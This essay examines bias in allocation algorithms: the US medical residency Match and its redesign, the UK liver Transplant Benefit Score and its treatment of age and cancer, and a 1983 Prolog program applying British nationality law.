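| Student 2 | Program B | Program A |
| Program A | Student 2 | Student 1 |
| Program B | Student 1 | Student 2 |

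If the programs make the offers, Program A makes an offer to Student 2 and Program B to Student 1. Each student receives only one offer and accepts it, so the procedure stops after one round. Both programs get their first choice and both students get their second. If the students apply instead, Student 1 applies to Program A and Student 2 to Program B. Each program has only one applicant and accepts, so the students get their first choices and the programs get their second.

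Both results are stable. When the programs make the offers, Student 1 would rather be at Program A, but Program A already has its first choice and so has no reason to swap.

A student who understood this could sometimes get around it. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a commentary on the Match's history, points out that because hospitals made the offers, students had an incentive to shorten their lists. Suppose Student 1 lists only Program A. Program B can't place Student 1, so it makes an offer to Student 2, who prefers Program B and gives up a place at Program A. Program A then offers that place to Student 1, and both students get their first choice. The trick was risky, because if Program A had preferred a third applicant to Student 1, Student 1 would have ended up without a job.

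The organisers answered the criticism in 1981 by saying that the algorithm copied what happened without a computer, since hospitals had always made the offers and students had accepted or declined them. Friedman and Nissenbaum treat this as an account of where the bias came from. Hospitals had an advantage before the Match existed, and the designers built it into the procedure, which makes the bias a preexisting one.

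The organisers' argument has another weakness. They had created the Match because the old way of recruiting was intolerable, and they had already ended early contracts and exploding offers, so they needed a separate reason to keep favouring hospitals when their preferences conflicted with students'. The Match would have worked equally well using the same lists with students applying to hospitals.

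### Couples and the "leading member"

When the Match began, nearly all medical graduates were men, and its designers treated each applicant as an individual with one ranked list. By the 1970s, enough women were graduating that some new doctors were married to each other, and these couples usually wanted to live in the same place.

Friedman and Nissenbaum describe the rule that applied to couples until 1983. A dean first certified that the partners were a genuine couple. They then named one partner the "leading member", and each submitted a separate list of positions. The algorithm placed the leading member as if he or she were single. It then removed distant positions from the other partner's list and tried to place that partner near the leading member.

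In an invented example, Anna and Ben apply as a couple, with Anna as the leading member. She ranks a Boston hospital just above one in Chicago. Ben would love a job in Chicago and dislikes the only Boston program that would take him. As a couple, they would much prefer Chicago. The algorithm places Anna in Boston, deletes Chicago from Ben's list and gives him the job he dislikes. If the two Chicago hospitals also prefer Anna and Ben to the residents they got, the couple and both hospitals have a reason to disregard the result. The algorithm could not have avoided this, because couples could not specify which pairs of jobs they wanted.

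Significant numbers of couples started looking for jobs outside the Match in the 1970s. Friedman and Nissenbaum classify the Match's disadvantage to couples as emergent bias, because it became serious only when the applicants changed. That seems right about the original design of one list per person. The "leading member" rule is a little different, since its designers knew about couples and wrote it for them. It required couples to declare whose career came first, and those who thought their careers equally important could not say so.

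The remedy was to let couples rank pairs of positions. This solved Anna and Ben's problem, but it meant that a stable matching might not exist. Suppose two hospitals have one position each, and a couple will accept positions only if the wife goes to the first hospital and the husband to the second. A single applicant would take either job but prefers the first. The first hospital prefers the wife to the single applicant, and the second prefers the single applicant to the husband.

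Every possible placement gives somebody a reason to leave. If the couple get both jobs, the second hospital and the single applicant would rather have each other. If the single applicant takes the second job, the couple drop out and the single applicant moves to the first job, now vacant. But then the first hospital would rather have the wife, and the second has a vacancy for the husband, so the couple take both jobs again.

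In practice this has not stopped the Match. Roth and Peranson (1997) reported in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm* that the organisers had found a stable matching every year since at least the mid-1970s. About 4 percent of applicants took part as couples in the years they studied. In 2026, 1,258 couples submitted lists and 93.0 percent matched, close to the 93.5 percent for final-year students at American MD schools. These figures don't show how far down their lists the couples matched.

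### The redesign

The old argument over whether hospitals' or students' preferences should come first resumed in 1995, after an exchange of articles in *Academic Medicine*. The American Medical Student Association and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen group sided with the students, and medical schools reported that students were discussing how to game their rankings. That autumn the NRMP commissioned a new algorithm from Alvin Roth, an economist who had studied the Match for years, and Elliott Peranson, who had defended the existing one.

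In its simplest form, their algorithm has every applicant apply to the program at the top of their list. A program with q positions holds the best q applicants so far and rejects the rest. Anyone rejected applies to the next program on their list, and this repeats until there are no new applications. The result must be stable, because if an applicant prefers some program to the one she ends up with, that program must have already rejected her for applicants it preferred.

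The real Match is more complicated because some applicants' placements depend on others. If a program drops one member of a couple, the other may have to give up a position too, and the algorithm then has to check whether someone rejected earlier could take it. Some applicants also need a first-year position to go with a second-year one, and some programs transfer their unfilled positions to other programs. These links mean that the order of the algorithm's steps can affect the result. Roth and Peranson tried different orders on the lists from 1993, 1994 and 1995. When the order made a difference, it most often affected two applicants.

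They then ran the new algorithm on the lists that applicants and programs had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996, and compared the results with the old algorithm's. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the somewhat more than 20,000 applicants each year would have received a different placement, which is a couple of dozen people at most. About 0.5 percent of programs would have had a different result, most of them by just one resident.

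Most of the affected applicants did better under the new algorithm, but some did worse. Roth and Peranson explain how an applicant can lose out. Another applicant may move up to her first choice, a second-year position that also requires a first-year job elsewhere. If she takes that first-year job from him, he has to go further down his own list.

If students had already been gaming their lists, the lists would have hidden the effect the researchers were looking for. The researchers therefore also simulated simple markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. In a market with more than 10,000 positions, where each applicant ranked 15 programs, fewer than 0.1 percent of applicants got different results from the two procedures, even when applicants had no tastes in common. In a small specialty with about 100 positions and lists of up to 10 programs, the figure was about 2 percent.

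These simulations help explain why so little changed. Applicants can attend only a limited number of interviews, so the chains of conflicting preferences in the two-student example rarely form. If everyone could interview everywhere, the share of people affected would grow with the size of the market. Similar preferences also reduce that share. If all programs ranked the applicants in the same order and all applicants ranked the programs in the same order, there would be only one stable matching, so the result would be the same whichever side started.

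The NRMP's board voted in May 1997 to adopt the new algorithm, and the first match to use it took place in March 1998.

### How much bias is one applicant in a thousand?

Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote before these results were published. Their argument about the logic of the rule was sound, but they had no measurement of how often the conflict arose. Others could easily have imagined that it was common. The organisers' 1979 directory included a worked example of a hypothetical match. The Sheriff of Sodium reworked it and found that many students would have done better under the version of the rule in which students apply.

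Their definition of bias doesn't set a minimum size. A rule that favors employers whenever the two sides conflict is still one-sided if conflicts are rare, and someone who spends years in a second-choice program is no better off because few others did. On this view, the students were right that the old algorithm was biased, but wrong if they thought it explained why large numbers of them had missed their first choices. Nearly all of those students would have had the same result under an algorithm that favored students.

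The small number is also a poor reason to have kept the old rule. It measures what hospitals would lose from a change as well as what students would gain, and a hospital that gets its second choice for one position can recruit again next year, while most residents go through the match only once.

In the two-student example, only two stable matchings exist, and each gives one side everything it wants. The organisers could have chosen between them even-handedly by tossing a coin. One good argument for starting with applicants is that, in a simple market, no other list can then get them a better result than their true preferences. Programs with several positions have no such guarantee, whichever side starts. The guarantee for applicants isn't perfect in the real Match, but Roth and Peranson found that even under the old algorithm very few applicants could have gained by shortening their lists,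 and that those who tried were far more likely to hurt themselves.

### Rural hospitals

Rural hospitals regularly fill a smaller share of their positions than urban ones, and some critics blamed the algorithm. Friedman and Nissenbaum are reluctant to call this bias because most students would rather live in cities, and any procedure that took account of students' wishes would send more of them there. They test for bias by asking whether the disadvantage would disappear under an algorithm without the suspect feature. If the algorithm no longer started from hospitals' choices, hospitals would lose their advantage over students, but rural hospitals would still have vacancies.

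In *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals*, Roth (1986) gave this argument a mathematical basis. In a simple market, every stable matching leaves the same applicants without a job and the same positions unfilled. We can see why by comparing the stable matching that applicants like best, X, with any other stable matching, Y.

Everyone with a job in Y also has one in X, because applicants like X at least as much and would rather have a job on their list than none. So X places at least as many people as Y. If a hospital filled fewer positions in Y than in X, it would have a vacancy in Y, and at least one of its residents from X would be somewhere they liked less. The hospital and that resident would both prefer to be matched with each other, so Y would not be stable. Every hospital must therefore fill at least as many positions in Y as in X. Since the number of people placed equals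 the number of positions filled, the totals in X and Y must be equal. It follows that X and Y place the same people and give each hospital the same number of residents.

Switching from one stable procedure to another therefore can't fill a rural hospital's vacancies. The theorem is only approximately true of the real Match, because the Match includes couples and other linked placements, but Roth and Peranson found that very few positions switched between filled and unfilled when they changed the algorithm.

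The theorem applies when everyone's preferences and the number of positions are fixed. A hospital might attract more applicants with better pay or training, and a government could limit the number of positions in cities. Limiting city positions would fill rural vacancies partly by taking away jobs that students prefer, so it would need its own justification.

A similar shortage now affects primary care. Credentialing Resource Center's *Key takeaways from Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that hospitals filled 92.1 percent of primary care positions this year, down 1.4 percentage points, and that the NRMP planned to convene a panel on why students are avoiding family medicine. Overall, 2,862 positions went unfilled in the main match, although about 9,700 applicants did not get a first-year job. These applicants and the programs with openings had not listed each other, or the applicants had lost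 out to people ranked higher. The NRMP runs a second round for them in the same week.

### The dispute over the antitrust exemption

The current dispute in Washington is over whether hospitals should be allowed to hire residents through a common clearinghouse at all. In 2002 a group of residents filed an antitrust suit, *Jung v. AAMC*, against the Match and the institutions behind it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that exempts participation in a residency match from antitrust liability and bars plaintiffs from using the Match as evidence in antitrust cases.

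A House subcommittee opened an investigation in March 2025 and held a hearing that May. According to the AAMC's summary, *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*, some witnesses blamed the Match for low pay and restricted mobility, while others feared disorder without it. The AAMC, the medical schools' association, was itself a target of the inquiry.

The House Judiciary Committee staff report that followed, *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), calls the Match a monopoly and urges Congress to consider repealing the exemption. Participating programs must fill all their positions through a national match, and an applicant who rejects the result can be barred for one to three years or permanently. Residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, about half the median for nurse practitioners, and over 95 percent of hospitals paid all their new residents the same starting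 salary.

In an open letter to medical educators, NRMP (2025) answered similar criticisms from the subcommittee more than three months before the staff report came out. It said that it doesn't set pay or stop applicants from negotiating, and that the exemption doesn't protect hospitals that fix wages. It attributed low salaries to federal funding and to the surplus of applicants over positions.

The pay figures don't show whether the match lowers residents' salaries. Residents are trainees who need the job to get a licence, which weakens their bargaining position with or without a match, so comparing their pay with that of nurse practitioners can't isolate the match's effect. Uniform salaries could result from collusion or from hospitals paying by year of training. Still, the freedom to negotiate is of little use to applicants who can't hold two offers at once and ask one hospital to beat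 the other, and this limit applies whichever side the algorithm starts from.

U.S. Congress' *Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2025), introduced in the House that April, would repeal the exemption. A Senate version, U.S. Congress' *S. 4336* (2026), followed a year later. Both went to committee, and neither has become law. The Senate bill would leave the Match itself in place, according to its announcement, Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026). The announcement also says that roughly 20 percent of American medical graduates fail to find a residency each year. That figure is close to the failure rate in the main match for all applicants, including thousands from foreign schools. For final-year students at American MD schools, the rate was 6.5 percent in 2026, before the second round.

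The 1998 algorithm is still in use. In *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, Roth (2026) thinks it has handled offers and acceptances successfully, and that the congestion has moved to the earlier application stage, where electronic forms have made it easy to apply to many programs. This year's lawsuits concern that stage. One software company has accused a rival of unfair competition in the application market, and a physician in Arizona is suing the AAMC over what she says is a monopoly that overcharges applicants.

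## The UK liver scheme: ranking patients by predicted benefit

Every patient on the waiting list for a donated liver wants the same thing, so whoever runs the service has to decide what makes one patient's claim stronger than another's, whereas the residency match works from lists that applicants and hospitals write themselves. In the United Kingdom, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, makes that decision. Since March 2018 it has run the National Liver Offering Scheme, in which software predicts, for most adults, how much longer each patient would live with a particular liver than without it. The patient with the largest predicted gain gets the first offer. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026).

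### From regional lists to a national ranking

Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients according to estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). A patient's prospects therefore depended partly on which centre they attended and who else was waiting there. Centres usually measured need with the UKELD score, a fairly simple formula that estimates the severity of liver disease from the blood levels of a few substances.

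In November 2013 a working unit began comparing other ways to offer livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), it was asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later the unit recommended ranking patients by benefit.

Under the current policy, a liver from a brain-dead donor goes first to patients whose own liver has suddenly failed, and then to a few other priority groups, including some children and people who need more than one organ. If none of them takes it, the software chooses randomly between two lists. It has a 90% chance of choosing the main adult list, for people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. Otherwise it chooses a list for "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that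 UKELD does not capture well. That list is ordered by waiting time.

On the main list, the software excludes anyone who has an incompatible blood group or whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms. It calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for everyone else and ranks them from highest to lowest. The centre treating the top patient has 45 minutes to accept the liver. If it declines, the offer moves down the list.

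The scheme doesn't use the score to allocate every liver. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, the centre in the donor's zone still gets the first offer, and its doctors choose the patient. These livers carry about twice the risk of failure, but they accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

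### How the score works

The score is M2 − M1, where M2 is the patient's predicted survival over the five years after a transplant with the liver on offer, and M1 is their predicted survival over five years on the waiting list. Because M2 depends on the donor, a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.

The scheme predicts how many days a patient will survive over five years, with and without a transplant, and compares the two. The British Liver Trust, a charity, tells patients that it compares their chances of being alive in five years, which is roughly right. If S(t) is the probability that a patient is still alive on day t, predicted survival is the sum of S(t) over the 1,826 days in five years. A patient certain to survive all five years would get 1,826 days. If the probability fell in a straight line from 1 to one half, the sum would be about 1,370 days.

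Statisticians estimated these probabilities with Cox regression, a standard method that raises or lowers a baseline survival curve according to each patient's characteristics. In a presentation on the original score, NHS Blood and Transplant counted 21 facts about the recipient, such as age, the reason for the transplant and the number of tumours, and 7 about the donor, such as age and cause of death. The 2025 policy lists 16 for the recipient and 6 for the donor.

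The original M1 was based on the records of 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and M2 on 3,484 transplants in the same years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's November 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*. M1 counts a patient's removal from the list because of worsening health as a death.

Without correction, the waiting-list records would have made waiting look safer than it was. Doctors had generally given livers to the patients in greatest need, so people often left the list by transplant just when their risk of dying was high. The statisticians adjusted for this by giving extra weight to comparable patients who stayed on the list, which left wide margins of error around the results.

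### What the five-year limit leaves out

In 2024 researchers published a test of how age affects the benefit score, using synthetic data and the records of patients assessed by Edinburgh's transplant unit since 2002. Patients aged 60 and over were no sicker by the usual measures than those aged 25 to 49, and both groups had a median UKELD score of 56. However, the predictions used to calculate the benefit score differed greatly between the two groups.

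| Median prediction | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival after a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Survival without one | 263 days | 861 days |
| Difference | 1,336 days | 712 days |

Subtracting one median from another only illustrates the calculation. The actual median scores were 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger. Three-quarters of the older patients scored at least 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger patients scored 1,095 or less.

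Nearly all of the gap comes from the waiting-list prediction. The groups' predictions differ by 598 days without a transplant and by only 26 days with one.

Suppose doctors were certain that a woman of 30 would live thirty more years with a new liver. Her M2 still could not exceed 1,826 days, so the last twenty-five years would add nothing to her score. With 861 days predicted on the waiting list, she would score 965, far below a typical patient over 60.

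A long enough horizon would change the order. In an invented comparison, the same woman would live 861 days without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a man of 65 would live 263 days without a transplant and 10 years with one.

| Years counted (invented patients) | His gain | Her gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | The man |
| 10 | 9.3 years | 7.6 years | The man |
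| 15 | 9.3 years | 12.6 years | The woman |
| 30 | 9.3 years | 27.6 years | The woman |

Doubling the horizon to ten years doesn't change the ranking, because both patients would survive the full ten years with a liver, and he would still die sooner without one. She ranks above him only when the horizon passes about 11.6 years. Real patients' survival is uncertain, so the change would be more gradual, but someone still has to choose the horizon, and survival data can't determine that choice.

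The scheme's developers said they chose five years because data for this length of follow-up "were readily available", while data for longer follow-up were not, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, any resulting unfairness would be a technical bias. But the developers did not have five years of good data for the waiting list either, since few people are still waiting after two years. When they updated the score, they filled that gap with an estimated curve, drawing on other registries. They could have tried something similar for survival after a transplant, although longer forecasts would have been less reliable.

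There is also a moral case for a limit. Five more years may matter as much to someone of 65 as to someone of 30, and counting all future years would put almost every young adult ahead of almost every pensioner. After the scheme began, death rates became similar across the age range, a result one could reasonably call fair. A patient group had argued against the five-year cap in 2015, in comments that Narayanan and colleagues reprint. It warned that the cap would understate what younger patients stood to gain, and objected that they "have not yet had the chance to live their lives", which philosophers often call the fair innings argument. The developers heard this objection three years before the scheme launched, but kept the cap.

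People also disagree about whether the score's predictions are right. Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant, and object only to what the score leaves out. The researchers who ran the 2024 test were less sure, because short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might have distorted the predictions. If young patients die about as fast as equally sick older ones, the score is wrong even about the five years it counts.

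The test also showed that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough however ill they were. The modelling suggests that younger patients were at a severe disadvantage, but not quite that it was impossible for them to score high enough.

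### Why the score favoured patients without cancer

In March 2023, a letter in *The Lancet* described an even stranger result for patients with cancer. The software predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival on the list means a smaller predicted benefit from a transplant, so the patient with cancer ranked lower. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, such patients rarely received a liver through the score.

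Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cause was the use of separate formulas for the two groups. Figures in the methods paper make this plausible. The original waiting-list formula for people without cancer used 3,859 complete records, and the one for people with cancer used 660. Hospital inpatients made up 17 percent of those without cancer and 4 percent of those with it. Each formula could look sensible on its own, and the absurd result appeared only when someone put the same patient through both.

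The choice of baseline year may have made things worse. Both formulas used the year a patient joined the list, and NHS Blood and Transplant assigned everyone who joined after 2012 to the earliest year in the data, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. The organisation's statisticians later found that the survival curve changed a great deal depending on which year they chose.

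A reader replying to Narayanan and colleagues' essay cited a defence of the score in *The Lancet*. The reader said that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify ranking some of them lower, but it does not explain how a tumour could make an otherwise identical patient live longer.

The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a unit to investigate. The unit simulated 14 versions of the score and compared them by the number of deaths and removals from the list, total years of life, and how often a patient with liver cancer came first. The last comparison makes sense only with some idea of how often cancer patients ought to come first. The main measures did not include the ages of the top-ranked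 patients.

New estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023, after a committee discussion, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the formulas for patients without cancer, although the factor had been statistically significant. Those in charge were evidently willing to override a statistical result they thought was wrong.

### What happened to deaths and waiting times

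Allen and colleagues, whose group included members of the committees that developed the scheme, found that in its first two years deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients survived longer from the date of listing. Survival after a transplant did not get worse. In simulations on historical records, ranking by benefit had also done better than ranking by waiting-list survival alone or by survival after a transplant alone.

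The five-year score may not be the only cause of the fall in deaths, because the service also moved from regional to national offering when it introduced the score in 2018. Under national offering, a liver can go to a very sick patient in a region with few donors, whatever formula ranks the patients. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that national offering, or a better measure of need, may explain the fall.

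Later results are more mixed. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adults who joined the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since it began, the annual share has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. This period includes the pandemic, which disrupted transplants. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

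Figures for waiting-list deaths also leave out much of what younger patients say they have lost, because a patient who gets a liver after years of illness counts as a success. Many people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts, are diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, and they commonly report longer waits than other patients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient who received a liver at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work during the second. Others recall feeling suicidal.

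Doctors have helped some of these patients with the livers that centres still allocate themselves. A young person who ranks too low nationally to be offered a liver may therefore depend on a local doctor's discretion, and on a type of liver that is more likely to fail.

### Need, benefit, life-years or equal chances

When the NHS designed the scheme, it considered giving priority to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most extra life from one. A fourth option is to give every patient the same chance. An invented example with one liver and three patients, none of whom would live beyond five years without a transplant, shows how much these principles can differ.

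| Patient (invented) | Expected years without a liver | Of the next five years, expected with one | Total expected years with one | Five-year gain | Lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 66 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Colin, 58 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 14 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| Jess, 30 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 32 | 2.0 | 29.6 |

Ranking patients by need puts Ruth first, because she will die soonest without a transplant. Most countries' schemes work this way, according to the British Liver Trust, and the rule is easy to understand. But Ruth also faces the riskiest operation, so the liver may do less good for her than it would for Colin.

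Ranking by benefit over five years puts Colin first. He is nearly as close to death as Ruth and much more likely to do well after the operation, which is the balance the working unit wanted. But if Ruth's operation were as safe as his, she could also expect to live 4.5 of the next five years. Her gain would rise to 4.2 years, and she would come first under both rules. When M2 is the same for everybody, ranking by M2 − M1 gives the same order as ranking by who is expected to die soonest.

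This is close to what happens in practice. The NHS accepts people onto the list only if it expects them to live at least five years after a transplant, so a five-year forecast shows little difference between them. Narayanan and colleagues report an M2 of about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, and conclude that the score mostly assesses need. This is awkward because the scheme was promoted mainly for also taking account of how well patients would do afterwards.

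Counting all the life-years gained puts Jess first by a wide margin. Choosing whoever will live longest after the transplant also puts her first, but that rule ignores how long people can wait and might favour a patient in no immediate danger. One objection to choosing Jess is that she can probably wait for another liver, while Ruth and Colin can't. If she gets one next year, waiting will have meant only a year of poor health, which is a much smaller loss than the table suggests.

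That objection depends on Jess getting the next liver. If another patient like Colin joins the list before it arrives, he will rank above her too. She is in the same position as the long job on MIT's time-shared computer, which might never run if short jobs kept arriving. Her score rises as she gets sicker, which gives her some protection, but she may have to become very ill before it is high enough to get her a liver.

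Giving the three patients equal chances would mean drawing lots. A lottery treats every death as equally serious, however long the patient would otherwise have lived. But Jess might win a liver she could have waited for, while Ruth dies. The scheme does something similar between groups by reserving 10 percent of livers for patients with variant syndromes, which is roughly their share of new registrations. Within that group, livers go to whoever has waited longest. John and Millum defend queues by arguing that they work much like a lottery among people in similar circumstances. That defence fits this list better than it would fit Ruth, Colin and Jess.

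None of the four principles directly accounts for how much patients suffer while they wait. PSC Support and the other patient organisations asked the NHS to include quality of life on the waiting list in the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting life-years for quality can give disabled people lower priority. That warning applies mainly to schemes that discount the years after treatment if a patient will still be disabled, whereas the organisations wanted to give more weight to people who are suffering now.

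Some patients also think it matters how someone became ill. Trivedi said they found the age effect particularly unfair because younger people had often had liver disease since birth or childhood, while many older people's illness came from drinking. A score based on survival does not reflect that view, and a committee that wanted to include it would have to decide how many days to deduct from a patient's score if drinking caused the illness.

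### The review and the rules in force

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the score existed. A *Financial Times* investigation of November 2023, summarised by Narayanan and colleagues, told her story. When she asked the NHS how the score worked, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. She finally saw how it treated age by using a web app from surgeon Ewen Harrison's team, which lets anyone enter a patient's details and see the result.

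An age rule is easier to challenge when it is visible in the order of the queue. Until this month, children waiting for a heart ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

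NHS Blood and Transplant asked patients and the public for their views on the liver scheme in early 2025 and had draft recommendations by that September. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, the reviewers recommended a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. They acknowledged that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. They also proposed an immediate appeals process, extra points for certain diagnoses, and a tool for patients to calculate their own scores.

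The draft said that the new scheme should not use age "as an unadjusted variable". The effect of this depends on how the designers define need. If need means the severity of liver disease on a scale like UKELD, Edinburgh's younger and older patients would have about equal need. If it means the predicted risk of dying without a transplant, older patients could come first again, since the current formula gives them 263 days without one and younger patients 861. Removing age altogether would avoid the ambiguity, but if age does make waiting more dangerous, more older people would die on the list. Narayanan and colleagues prefer to collect better data, or to require the software to keep recipients' ages within limits that society has chosen.

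The reviewers had finished by the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work would move to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, had co-written the *Lancet* letter about the cancer results.

The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks most adults by the Transplant Benefit Score, which predicts benefit over five years and includes age among the recipient factors. PSC Support noted that some changes to the scheme had still not been made more than five years after the NHS agreed to them. It asked that, until a new system had proved fair, centres keep their discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

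## Programs that assume a certain kind of user: nationality law and identity forms

The liver scheme's formulas use facts that specialist centres record for every patient. Many other programs depend on what a clerk or a member of the public types in, so they work properly only if that person understands the questions and has answers the software can accept. A 1983 program from Imperial College London that applied British nationality law is a useful first example because its developers published their rules and explained where they had trouble.

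### A clause of the Act as a rule

The British Nationality Act 1981 came into force on 1 January 1983. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Sadri, then a student, spent that summer translating about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logic. The team wanted to test Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for a chain of rules that proves an answer. The Act suited this partly because it was fairly self-contained and there was no case law on it yet.

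The first clause covers people born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect. They are British citizens if either parent, at the time of the birth, was a citizen or was "settled" there, which roughly means living in the country with no time limit on their stay. In condensed form, the rules for this clause are:

```
citizen(X, D)           if born_in_UK(X) and born_on(X, D)
                        and act_in_force(D) and qualifying_parent(X, D)
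qualifying_parent(X, D) if parent(Z, X, D) and citizen(Z, D)
qualifying_parent(X, D) if parent(Z, X, D) and settled(Z, D)
```

X is the child, D is the date of birth and Z is a parent. To find out whether X is a citizen, the computer starts from the conclusion and works back through the conditions. If neither a stored fact nor another rule settles a condition, the computer displays a question for the user.

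### An unmarried British father

Suppose Tom, a British citizen, and Maria, a Brazilian student on a temporary visa, were not married when their son Leo was born in London in June 1983. Leo meets the conditions on place and date, so the program checks for a qualifying parent. Maria is neither British nor settled. Tom is British, but section 50(9) of the Act counted a man as the "father" only of his legitimate children, while it counted a woman as the "mother" of all of hers. The condition parent(Tom, Leo, D) therefore fails, and Leo is not a citizen under the first clause.

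| Parents of a child born in London in June 1983 (invented; the foreign parent is not settled) | Does the British parent count as a parent? | Citizen at birth? |
|---|---|---|
| British mother, foreign father, unmarried | Yes | Yes |
| British father, foreign mother, married | Yes | Yes |
| British father, foreign mother, unmarried | No | No |

The programmers at first wrote "parent" without a date. Under section 47, a child could become legitimate if the parents married later, so the programmers had to add a date and change every rule that mentioned parents.

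The program applied the law correctly, and a version that called Leo British would have misled him. Friedman and Nissenbaum, who use the program as an example, class the unequal treatment of fathers as preexisting bias because it came from the Act. Unlike an unhelpful official, the software let users see the rule behind any question or answer. But the sample session in the article about the program omits illegitimate children to keep it easy to follow, so readers never see marriage affect the result. A bare "no" would also have been poor advice, because Leo could still have registered as a citizen if Maria had become settled while he was a minor.

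Parliament later changed the definition of a father, but not for people already born. People with a British father and unmarried parents can now apply to register as British citizens, under guidance in UK Visas and Immigration's *Form UKF* (2019), last updated in July 2026. Leo would now be 43 and would still have to apply for a status that a child of married parents got at birth. UK Visas and Immigration's *Registration as a British Overseas Territories citizen (BOTC(F))* (2022) covers the equivalent problem in the overseas territories and applies to people born before July 2006.

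### Questions for an expert

In the sample session, a user asks whether a boy named Peter is British. Peter's father, William, was born in 1952, so a different section of the Act determines whether William was a citizen. The user must state whether William had the "right of abode" under the Immigration Act 1971 on 31 December 1982. Sergot and colleagues acknowledge that answering this requires knowledge of earlier legislation, and suggest that an expert or a second program could supply the answer.

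An immigration lawyer could probably answer, but a volunteer at an advice centre might well type "no" because nothing in William's papers mentions a right of abode. The program would then apply the rules correctly to a false answer, and Peter could lose his claim to citizenship through his father. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms this would be emergent bias, since the harm would come from giving the program to people with less legal knowledge than it required. The Act also contains vague conditions such as "good character". The program assumed that these were met and attached them to its answer, which would be that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. An official would know how the Home Office judges character, but Peter's family might not.

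Missing information could also lead to a wrong answer, even if the user made no mistake. Prolog usually relies on the Closed World Assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. This is reasonable for exceptions such as renunciation, because if nobody has shown that Peter renounced his citizenship, he presumably didn't. But it is dangerous for abandoned babies, because the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as British unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents are unknown, the computer can't find a qualifying parent, so it treats "not born to a qualifying parent" as true and denies the baby citizenship. The programmers noticed that this was the opposite of the Act's purpose, and changed the rule so that the question of a qualifying parent arose only after both parents had been identified.

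### Case law and the programmers' defence

The program also could not incorporate court decisions on its own, because it contained only the text of the Act. Its programmers expected case law to develop and were already working on how to represent it. They could have added rules by hand, but they found that once the program had hundreds of rules, even a minor change could require major restructuring.

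*When a nationality decision is beyond the Convention's reach* (Howarth, 2026) describes a Court of Appeal judgment on a woman in the United Arab Emirates who wanted to challenge sex discrimination in nationality legislation. The court held that she could not rely on the European Convention on Human Rights because she was outside the United Kingdom's jurisdiction for that purpose. Someone in her position also needs to know whether she can challenge the law, which a translation of the Act would not tell her.

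Sergot and colleagues say they never meant the program to become "a fully functional system". Sadri had no expert legal help, the group ran only a limited number of tests, and the version working at the end of 1983 had about 150 of an estimated 500 rules.

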